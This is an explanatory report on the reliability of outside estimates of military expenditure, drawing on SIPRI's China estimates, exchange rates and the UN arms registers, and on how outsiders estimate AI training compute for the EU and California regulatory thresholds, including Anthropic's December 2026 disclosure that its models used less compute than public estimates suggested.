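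The 2021 revision affected the total more than any plausible change to the 90 per cent figure would. It cut the estimate for 2019 by 142 billion yuan, or 8 per cent, almost entirely because of the armed police and construction. But it barely altered the trend. Spending grew by 130 per cent between 2010 and 2019 on the old estimate and by 132 per cent on the new one, while the official budget grew by 127 per cent.

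That stability is less reassuring because, when SIPRI lacks a recent figure for an item, it often extends the last one at the growth rate of an official budget. If China moved military spending out of its defence budget and into items that SIPRI projects this way, the estimate could miss the shift for years, as it missed the fall in the armed police budget.

Other estimates for recent years mostly fall close to SIPRI's. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares the 2025 figures with the figure from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. For 2024, the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives a range, and *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, by Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham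 (2024), gives an academic estimate.

| Source | Year | Estimate ($ billion, market exchange rates) | Multiple of official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2025 | 335.5 | 1.36 |
| IISS | 2025 | 341 | 1.38 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | 304–377 | 1.32–1.63 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | 333 | 1.43 |

The agreement among the four estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. SIPRI and the IISS both start from the official total and add what they think it omits. Fravel and colleagues estimated research spending separately, from defence industries and national research programmes, and got 15 per cent of the official budget, compared with SIPRI's 14 per cent. However, according to their appendix, *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), they also benchmarked several items, including research, against SIPRI.

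The Pentagon's estimates of China's military spending have moved closer to other, lower estimates. In 2002, the Pentagon suggested that China might be spending four times its official budget or more, according to CSIS. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* notes that the Pentagon's 2024 report put spending 40–90 per cent above the official budget. The 2025 report put it 32–63 per cent above. Tian and Su think that the official budget has become more complete.

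Yerger and colleagues put China's spending in 2020 at about $500 billion, nearly twice SIPRI's figure, and the US senator Dan Sullivan has spoken of about $700 billion. Yerger and colleagues add research at universities and defence companies, which SIPRI does not count separately. They treat as military about half the research budget of universities that an Australian institute rates "very high risk" based on how closely they work with the military. This is a rougher assumption than SIPRI's 90 per cent. Most of the remaining difference comes from how Yerger and colleagues convert yuan into dollars.

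### Exchange rates and prices

SIPRI converts each country's spending into dollars at the average market exchange rate for the year. To compare years, it removes inflation using the country's consumer price index, because it wants to know what else the money could have bought. For example, Iran's military spending rose in rials in 2025, but inflation was 42 per cent, so SIPRI records a fall of 5.6 per cent in real terms.

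Market exchange rates can understate what a poorer country's money buys at home, where soldiers' pay, for example, may be much lower in dollars. Economists therefore also use purchasing power parity (PPP), an exchange rate at which the same goods cost the same in both countries. In the most extreme cases, PPP raises a country's spending in dollars tenfold, according to SIPRI's *Sources and methods for military expenditure data*, an appendix to one of its older yearbooks.

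The dollar value of China's military spending depends heavily on what the military is buying. In World Bank price data for 2017, one dollar was worth 6.8 yuan at the market rate and 4.2 yuan at purchasing power parity (PPP) for the whole economy, but the PPP rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan, so equipment cost more in China than the market rate implied. Fravel and colleagues therefore convert each part of the budget separately. Compared with using market rates, this raises their 2024 estimate for personnel from $69 billion to $147 billion and lowers the estimate for equipment from $86 billion to $67 billion. The total rises from $333 billion to $471 billion.

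They argue that the $700 billion claims are wrong for two reasons. Some of the studies behind them apply the rate for the whole economy to fighter aircraft as well as to wages. These studies also add off-budget items for China but not for the United States, where veterans' care alone cost $369 billion. When both countries' spending is counted the same way, China's was 36–38 per cent of America's.

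The same reasoning would apply to computing. Fravel and colleagues list advanced semiconductors among the technologies China has to import, so a PPP rate based on the prices of things like rice and rent would badly overstate how many AI chips a given sum in yuan could buy.

### States that publish nothing

If a government releases no official data, SIPRI leaves its entry blank. SIPRI says its estimates never rest on assumptions or extrapolations, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent or the coast guard's ships. In practice, the rule means that SIPRI estimates spending only when it has an official figure to build on.

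SIPRI fills short gaps in its world and regional totals by assuming that the missing country's spending followed its region's trend. Otherwise, a country that dropped out for one year would make total spending appear to fall. SIPRI leaves out countries that have lacked data for many years. These are currently Turkmenistan (last data from 1999), Eritrea and Uzbekistan (2003), Djibouti (2008), Laos (2013), the United Arab Emirates and Yemen (2014), North Korea (2018) and Sudan (2021). It also excludes Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, because it lacks the economic data to convert their spending into constant dollars.

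Omitting a country's spending lowers its region's total by a larger percentage than the world total. For example, if the United Arab Emirates spent $25.4 billion in 2025, as Algeria did, including that spending would raise the world total by less than 1 per cent and the Middle East total by about 12 per cent. SIPRI marks its Middle East total of $218 billion as uncertain.

### Why the total does not reveal spending on AI

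World military expenditure reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI. That was 2.9 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation, and 2.5 per cent of the world's economic output. The United States spent $954 billion, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion. About $89 billion of China's total lies outside its official budget, which is as much as the United Kingdom spends on its military.

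None of these figures shows how much was spent on AI. China divides the military spending it reports to the United Nations into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. The equipment share reached 42.4 per cent in 2024, according to CSIS, but that category includes both warships and software. Russia publishes even less about its budget. SIPRI estimates that a line called "classified residual" made up around 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget in 2025.

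Analysts also cannot detect AI spending from changes in estimated total military spending. If the Chinese army had spent 20 billion yuan on AI in 2019 and doubled that the next year, the increase would have been about 1 per cent of SIPRI's estimate and one-seventh of the amount by which SIPRI revised that estimate in 2021.

Military AI research may also sit in the part of the Chinese accounts that outsiders know least about. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to separate AI from other state-funded research. It used data from two large funding programmes for civilian work, but its defence estimate is rougher because it had to start from money that the finance ministry did not assign to any line item. SIPRI's research figure comes from a similar remainder, which has no subheadings separating AI from missiles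 and everything else.

The United States publishes budget figures and descriptions for individual programmes, so researchers can at least search for the ones that mention AI. Chinese contract notices give a partial view of individual purchases, but researchers cannot add them up to calculate AI's share of the military budget.

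## Why are these datasets trusted, and where have they failed?

People trust SIPRI's figures mostly because its researchers use published sources, explain their methods and keep each country's figures comparable from year to year. But SIPRI produced no military spending data in 1993 and 1994, and its staff have had to rebuild the series three times. Governments also report their own figures through the United Nations. Those figures have an official standing that SIPRI's lack, but most governments do not take part.

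### An institute to supply disarmament talks

Swedish prime minister Tage Erlander proposed a peace research institute in 1964 to mark 150 years of peace in Sweden, according to SIPRI's *History*. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's ambassador to the nuclear disarmament talks in Geneva, chaired the commission that planned it, and parliament established SIPRI as an independent foundation on 1 July 1966. *Snakes and ladders* (Perlo-Freeman and Sköns, 2016) credits Myrdal with the original idea. She wanted impartial data on nuclear weapons as a basis for disarmament proposals. By the time SIPRI opened, the plan had grown to include chemical and biological weapons, arms transfers and military spending.

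Neutral figures were useful during the Cold War because a Soviet delegate had little reason to accept an American estimate of Soviet spending. An institute in a neutral country, working from published documents, could at least show both sides where a number came from. In the institute's first yearbook, its researchers warned that the spending figures were often unsuitable for comparing countries, though good for measuring how fast spending was rising.

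### What a reader can check

Perlo-Freeman and Sköns both led the spending project, so theirs is an insider's account, and a frank one. They put its credibility down to clear methods, carefully recorded open sources, a narrow focus and openness about the limits of the data. With SIPRI's independence, corrections and archive added, this gives a set of tests for any dataset of this kind, including one on AI chips:

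| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Independence | Could anyone who pays for the figures, or appears in them, change them? |
| Open sources | Can an outsider read the same evidence? |
| Published methods | Could another researcher repeat the calculation? |
| Consistency | Does the same definition apply in every year? |
| Correction | Do the producers revise old figures when better evidence turns up? |
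| Archive | Will the evidence survive after the staff leave and the web pages disappear? |
| Accuracy | How close did past figures come to what people learned later? |

SIPRI is independent of governments, but not completely. The Swedish government adopted its statutes. Former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven chairs its board, and the other seven members come from abroad. According to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026), the Swedish parliament's core grant was 28.4 million kronor, a quarter of operating income and enough to cover just over a third of staff costs. Most of the remaining income, 78.9 million, came from outside funders for particular projects. The government authorised another 14 million in 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025).

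SIPRI refuses money from anyone who seeks to influence its results, and it publishes its donors, which lets readers judge whether any of them could bias its work. In 2023 they included Taiwan's defence ministry, which has an interest in how large China's military budget looks. The ministry gave about 177,000 kronor, too little to matter much.

Under its open-source rule, SIPRI accepts data from a government agency or an arms manufacturer only if it may cite the source, according to an older SIPRI fact sheet. It has also generally avoided figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the former US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, because those organizations did not always use open sources.

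The rule lets readers check a figure but doesn't guarantee that it is right. When every source for a country agrees exactly, Perlo-Freeman and Sköns suspect that the sources all copied the same official number. They also mention a Nigerian government inquiry that found about $6 billion of extra-budgetary spending on arms purchases between 2007 and 2015, which readers of Nigeria's defence budget could not have seen. Senior officials misappropriated a significant part of that money, and no weapons came from that part.

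SIPRI has become more open over time. When it issued the fact sheet, it published its methods but not its full datasets, and researchers had to ask for the basic data case by case. Anyone can now download the spending database, but SIPRI still does not publish the sources behind each entry in its arms transfers data.

The researchers had to adjust the older figures a lot to keep each country's spending series consistent. If two sources differed by less than about 3 per cent in the year where they met, they joined them directly. Otherwise they usually scaled one to fit the other. The adjustment exceeded 50 per cent at some point in the series for nine countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Estimates and highly uncertain figures make up 37 per cent of the data before 1988 and 16 per cent from 1988 onwards.

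SIPRI revises past spending figures every year and has withdrawn figures it could not defend. In 1987 it stopped publishing world and regional totals, partly because it lacked reliable data for the Soviet Union and China. It resumed only after commissioning new estimates for both countries in the late 1990s. SIPRI still gives no world total for 1991 because it has no Soviet figure for that year.

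The newest of these safeguards is SIPRI's *National Budget Archive*, which holds copies of the government documents behind the spending estimates, with web links where possible, but only from the 2021 data onwards. For that data, SIPRI still has the evidence if a finance ministry redesigns its website and the original documents disappear.

### Lost records and three reconstructions

Elisabeth Sköns arrived at SIPRI as a student in late 1978 to compile tables of military spending. She inherited the yearbooks, a small box of cards listing sources for some countries, instructions, blank worksheets and a calculator. She started again, with two worksheets for each country.

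The project lost its records a second time after she had rebuilt them. During a change of staff it produced no data in 1993 or 1994, and the yearbooks for those years have no spending tables. Staff also left no record of the sources and calculations for 1985–97. Most of the published numbers still existed, but a new researcher could not tell how a predecessor had reached them, so could not safely correct or extend them. Sköns came back and rebuilt ten years of data for 158 countries.

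| Completed | Years rebuilt | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Back to 1950 | Sköns |
| 1998 | 1988–97 | Sköns, with outside experts |
| 2015 | Before 1988, in some cases to 1949 | Perlo-Freeman, with interns and guest researchers |

For almost two decades after the second reconstruction, SIPRI's consistent data went back only to 1988. Perlo-Freeman explained in *65 years of military spending* that the methods behind the older figures had varied, so researchers could not meaningfully compare spending before and after that year. For example, they could not use SIPRI's data to tell whether a country was spending more in 2010 than at the height of the cold war.

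Two applications for grants to fix this failed. Work began in 2010 because a doctoral student, Jennifer Brauner, needed older data on the Middle East for her research and came to SIPRI as an intern to collect it. Other volunteers continued the work one region at a time until 2015. Defence economists tried out the data before SIPRI released it in November 2016.

The volunteers could not extend the Soviet or Chinese figures further back, because those countries needed dedicated studies by experts. The new series has inflation-adjusted figures for 1970 for 66 per cent of the 131 countries independent at the time, and for 1950 for 22 per cent of the 83 independent then. A small part of the older data still comes from what Perlo-Freeman and Sköns call unidentified sources, which they found on earlier SIPRI worksheets.

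Lack of funding for routine maintenance was a bigger problem for SIPRI's database than the risk that funders would influence its figures. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns describe the database as something "everyone wants to use, no one wants to fund". Six researchers and assistants now work on military spending and arms production, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure*. Outside experts cover what the staff cannot, typically for $150–500 a year, so they must work largely out of goodwill. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns name 24 of them, with specialities from Georgia to Guatemala.

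Having too few staff can also leave errors uncorrected. In 2016 the two authors listed an updated study of China among the improvements they wanted, and noted that it would need funding. SIPRI did not publish one until 2021, and by then some of its projections had been wrong for years.

### When governments report on themselves

Diplomats debated a public register of armaments at the League of Nations in the 1920s, but only the Gulf War of 1990–91 led to the creation of one. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) describes the register's history. The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Acronym Institute pointed out that governments, rather than private research institutes, were supplying the data for the first time.

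The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft and armed drones, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Governments chose them as the weapons most needed for an attack. The Register therefore excludes larger surface-to-air missile systems, which SIPRI counts. States may also report small arms, weapons they already hold and purchases from their own industries.

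The minimum entry does not have to specify models, so a state that imports 10 tanks of one model and 15 of another from the same seller need only report 25 tanks. Exporters and importers both report, so a reader can compare their accounts of the same deal. These accounts often differ, partly because officials interpret the categories differently.

Wezeman and colleagues argue that the numbers and types of major arms transferred rarely stay secret for long. They value the Register because its figures are official, so one government can raise them with another without first having to defend a newspaper report. The Register can serve this purpose only if governments submit data.

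| Transfers in | UN members reporting |
|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 54% on average |
| 2002–11 | 49% on average |
| 2012–21 | 28% on average |
| 2022 | 79 states (41%) |
| 2023 | 72 states (37%) |
| 2024 | 76 states (39%) |
| 2025, by August 2026 | 72 states (37%) |

The figures from 2022 onwards come from the secretariat of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). They appear to include some reports that the UN had posted on its website but not yet added to the Register's database, so the recovery may be a little smaller than it looks.

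Less paperwork probably explains part of it. Members of the treaty must report their arms trade every year in nearly the same format as the Register, and since the reports for 2021 they have been able to tick a box that lets the UN copy the data across. Members gave that permission in 31 of 80 treaty reports for 2021 and in 41 of 70 for 2025.

A legal duty to report helps, but many required reports are still missing. SIPRI (2026) found that states submitted 77 per cent of the Arms Trade Treaty reports due for 2019 and 68 per cent of those due for 2024. Some of that fall is due to timing. According to the treaty's secretariat, the rate for 2021 rose from 62 per cent to 72 per cent as late reports came in. New members also tend to have weaker systems. Among the 61 states whose duty to report goes back to 2015, the rate for 2024 was 83 per cent.

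The reports' contents are weaker than the totals suggest. The Stimson Center (2025) notes that states may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Of the first 69 states to report for 2022, 19 let only other treaty members read their reports. The ATT Monitor, a civil society project, judged that only 23 per cent of members had filed a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent.

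The other UN system, the Report on Military Expenditures, dates from 1980. *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022) describes its four forms: a large matrix of costs and branches of the armed forces, a simplified form with fewer boxes, a form for a single total, and a nil form for states without armed forces. Participation peaked at 81 states in 2002, the year the simplified form appeared, then fell to 47 for 2019 and 43 for 2020. SIPRI also sends governments its own yearly request for spending data (Perdomo and Blomström, *The reporting of military expenditure data*).

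### Why states stop reporting

Secrecy explains little of the decline in spending reports to the UN. Of the 168 states whose spending SIPRI estimated for 2021, 152 published their military budgets at home. Most of the governments that did not report to the UN had therefore already released the main figure it asked for.

The forms are one obstacle. SIPRI examined the budgets of nearly 150 countries for its guide, and none followed the structure of the long form. In 2020 and 2021, no state filled it in completely. The 30 April deadline also comes before many governments have closed their accounts for the previous year, so many report planned spending instead of actual spending.

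Officials in South East Asia described similar trouble with the Register. The request usually arrives in February, and several agencies have to agree on what to release by the 31 May deadline. When the official who knows the procedure changes jobs, that knowledge is often lost. SIPRI heard this from only three countries, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, and governments willing to discuss their reporting are probably not the most reluctant to report. A UN fund that promotes arms regulation also paid for the study.

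Some states may see little benefit in reporting. UN expert groups have suggested that the Register does not address many states' most pressing security needs. It also treats states unequally, because a country has to disclose the tanks it imports but not those it builds itself. The South East Asian officials recognised the imbalance but said it did not affect their decisions. Reporting is easiest for a state with nothing to declare, and 16 of Viet Nam's 23 reports up to 2022 were nil returns. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, also invited "rolling nil returns" for 2026.

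Politics has become a larger obstacle, and a shorter reporting form will not remove it. SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that states are increasingly unwilling to accept transparency measures because they think openness could help their adversaries.

### Wide use and accuracy

SIPRI counted more than 79,000 news articles that featured its work in 2025. That number is approximate, as its annual review gives both 6,419 and 7,800 as the number of outlets that covered the spending data in launch week. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military spending drew heavily on SIPRI's figures. Even the ATT Secretariat (2026), which collects official reports, used SIPRI's data to identify the 50 largest exporters and show that 33 of them had joined the treaty.

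None of this tests whether the figures are accurate. People may use them because they are free, cover nearly every country and have no obvious alternative.

Comparing datasets helps only when their makers explain how they compiled them. The two US government series that disagree so widely about the arms trade in 2014 also gave lower export figures for some European states than those states had published. The American analysts may have had good reasons, but they did not disclose their sources, so the World Peace Foundation could not judge whether they were right to discount the official numbers. According to SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions*, the figures governments report to the UN also often differ considerably from SIPRI's spending figures, but there a reader can at least look for the cause in the definitions.

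A better test would compare old estimates with facts that came out later. The closest example is SIPRI's revision of its own estimates for China, which changed individual items enormously but lowered the 2019 total by only 8 per cent. This is reassuring about the total but casts serious doubt on the individual items. It also covers only one country in one year, and SIPRI was checking its own estimate.

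### Does openness restrain states?

UNODA argues that transparency reduces suspicion, gives early warning of a build-up and can encourage states to buy and make fewer weapons. The share of states reporting to the Register roughly halved between its first decade and its third, and the volume of arms transfers later reached its highest level since the cold war. These trends fit UNODA's argument, but causation could easily run the other way, because states that feel threatened both buy weapons and stop disclosing them. India and Pakistan reported every year in the Register's early period and still fought a war in 1999.

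Gaps in reporting that had nothing to do with tension would make a fairer test. If a state stopped reporting because the responsible official changed jobs, a researcher could check whether its neighbours then bought more weapons than they otherwise would have. Indonesia may be such a case, but the researcher would first need to find out why it stopped. It reported for 16 of the Register's first 17 years and then not at all from 2009 to 2022, while Singapore kept reporting. Even then, the neighbours could have looked up most of Indonesia's imports in SIPRI's database, so the comparison would measure what an official statement adds to information that was already public.

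## Can outsiders tell how much computing trained an AI model?

When a developer publishes a model's size, the amount of training data and the chip hours, outsiders can estimate its training compute to within about 25%. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep these figures secret, so estimates for their models can be off by a factor of three or more. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight, so an error of that size can lead to a wrong judgment about whether a model meets a legal threshold.

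### Counting the arithmetic

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total. This calculation, called the forward pass, takes two operations per parameter.

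Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the model's next guess is better. The computer has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the values passing from one layer of the model to the next. Each calculation takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four to the forward pass's two:

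training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trains a model on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice. The formula omits some smaller amounts of computing, mainly for comparisons between tokens, which make up a larger share of the total as texts get longer.

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. The other parameters aren't used to process that token, so the analyst should count only the active ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of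 10²⁵.

### Counting the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's own arithmetic, often 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 for anyone to try both methods. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It reported using 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days, and utilisation of 38–43 per cent. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used.

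| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips, at 38% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips, at 43% utilisation | The same × 0.43 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

The arithmetic matches Meta's own total, and the chip method gives an estimate 10–25 per cent higher. Some of the chip hours probably went on restarts, tests or later stages of training.

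The agreement makes the estimates look slightly more reliable than they are. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the model's arithmetic by what the chips could have done at full speed, so the second estimate already contains the first, and comparing them mostly checks the chip hours. An outsider who knew the hours and guessed at utilisation of 30–50 per cent would get between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵, which is still quite a good estimate.

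Number formats can cause a larger error. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training and reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run, on a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent utilisation would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit speed and 7.6 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit speed. The arithmetic gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, so knowing the right format would have made the estimate worse, because DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak.

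### When a developer publishes nothing

Few leading developers publish as much as Meta did. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 technical report on the model. AI laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates major developers' disclosures out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

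Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the main public record of training compute, a database that passed 3,000 models in 2025. It includes a smaller set of notable models, which can qualify by setting a new best result on a recognised test, drawing more than 1,000 citations, becoming historically important or coming into wide use. Epoch warns that smaller models are less likely to meet these criteria or to have public documentation. A disclosure rate calculated from the database would therefore probably overstate the rate for AI models in general.

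Each estimate has a confidence label. "Confident" means that Epoch sees a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of about 3 of its estimate. For "likely" the factor is about 10, and for "speculative" about 30. These labels are more useful than SIPRI's brackets, which mark a figure as uncertain but not by how much. Uncertainty this large makes it hard to apply a legal threshold from outside. Even for a "confident" estimate, the whole range is on one side of 10²⁶ only if the estimate is above 3 × 10²⁶ or below about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

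When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch's researchers look for indirect evidence, such as a press report about the chips, an executive's remark about cost or the model's test scores. If they find too little, they leave the entry blank.

An analyst can estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores by finding models with similar scores and known compute, then assuming that this model needed about as much. If its developer trains more efficiently than others do, the estimate will be too high. Nobody can use the estimate to test whether compute predicts ability, because the analyst assumed that it does.

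### What the thresholds require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the computing used to produce artificial training data. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

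California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, again counting later training. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

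| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who reports | The model's provider | The model's developer |
| To whom | European Commission | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| What they report | That a model has reached the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of some risk assessments |
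| What becomes public | A list of models with systemic risk | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report on each new frontier model |

Neither law requires developers to publish the compute figure. European officials can request it, since providers must record it in their technical documentation. Under both laws, the developer first calculates the figure and decides whether the law applies. A journalist who wants to check that decision has to rely on estimates.

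New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

California may require developers to disclose more. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That would reveal something about a company's research, but not how much computing went into a particular model. The legislature has not yet acted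 on either recommendation.

Fixed thresholds cover more models as training runs grow. According to Epoch, xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts with 90 per cent confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the thresholds over time. Both forecasts assume that leading developers will keep using more computing for each model, which Anthropic's disclosure makes less certain.

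### The disclosures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on social media and wrote that many of the models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the state of the art.

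Outsiders had usually put the figures higher:

| Earlier claim | Model | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A "10²⁶ FLOP model" (early 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It was not one |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Claude Opus 4 series | Most 2026 models were below 10²⁶ |
| About 10²⁷ (November 2026) | Leading models in general | The same |

Anthropic corrected the first claim in March 2025, and Willison (2025) recorded the correction on his blog. The company added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which an outsider could have used to make a rough estimate of the training compute. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, then $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million.

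The second figure is a guess by Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong. He worked partly from Anthropic's prices, using guesses about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run to estimate how large a model the company could afford to offer. He arrived at about 650 billion active parameters and assumed 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens in total. The formula then gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

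After the disclosure, Nesov revised these numbers in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵. His estimate of the model's size fell by less than a third, but his estimate of training compute fell by three-quarters. The calculation uses the number of parameters twice, once directly and once to get the number of tokens, so it squares any error in size. Nesov adjusted the new estimate to fit the disclosure, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

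His estimate of the hardware changed less, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He had assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit, which needs more chip time for the same number of operations. Someone who had correctly counted the chips in the data centre could still have been wrong about the FLOP.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave the third figure four days before the disclosure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. His estimate may still be right for some companies' models, since Anthropic's disclosure covers only its own.

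The disclosure may not cover all of Anthropic's best models either. Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Because the disclosure gives an upper limit for a majority of models without naming them, nobody can use it to correct a particular database entry. It is much better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their size.

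Anthropic had reasons to disclose its figures, because low ones make its engineers look efficient and support its argument for a lower legal threshold. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also concedes that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively. None of this suggests that the figures are false, but in arms control terms they are a declaration that no inspector has checked.

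A compute total also depends on which training the developer counts. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation, and its own training run may need little compute only because an earlier run used a lot. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 was distilled from a larger Anthropic model. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's totals include the training after the first stage, so omitting that training does not explain the difference.

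### Is training compute the right thing to regulate?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute as a first filter. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer must notify the regulator, and the model is then evaluated more closely. Crossing the threshold does not prove that the model is dangerous, but the evaluation results help decide what precautions the developer has to take.

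Compute suits this role because it can be estimated early. A developer has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long before training begins, so a regulator can learn the approximate total before there is a model to test. Others can also help check the total. For example, a company that rents out the chips knows how many the developer used and for how long.

Both advantages are real, but they matter much less if training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. Critics give three reasons to think it isn't.

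**Reinforcement learning.** Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Kaplan shows how much this second stage can add by comparing pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before the second stage, with a score that Anthropic calculates from many tests of ability. 凤凰网 gives the figures:

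| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the ability scores also come from different test settings. The pattern within each company is still clear enough. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

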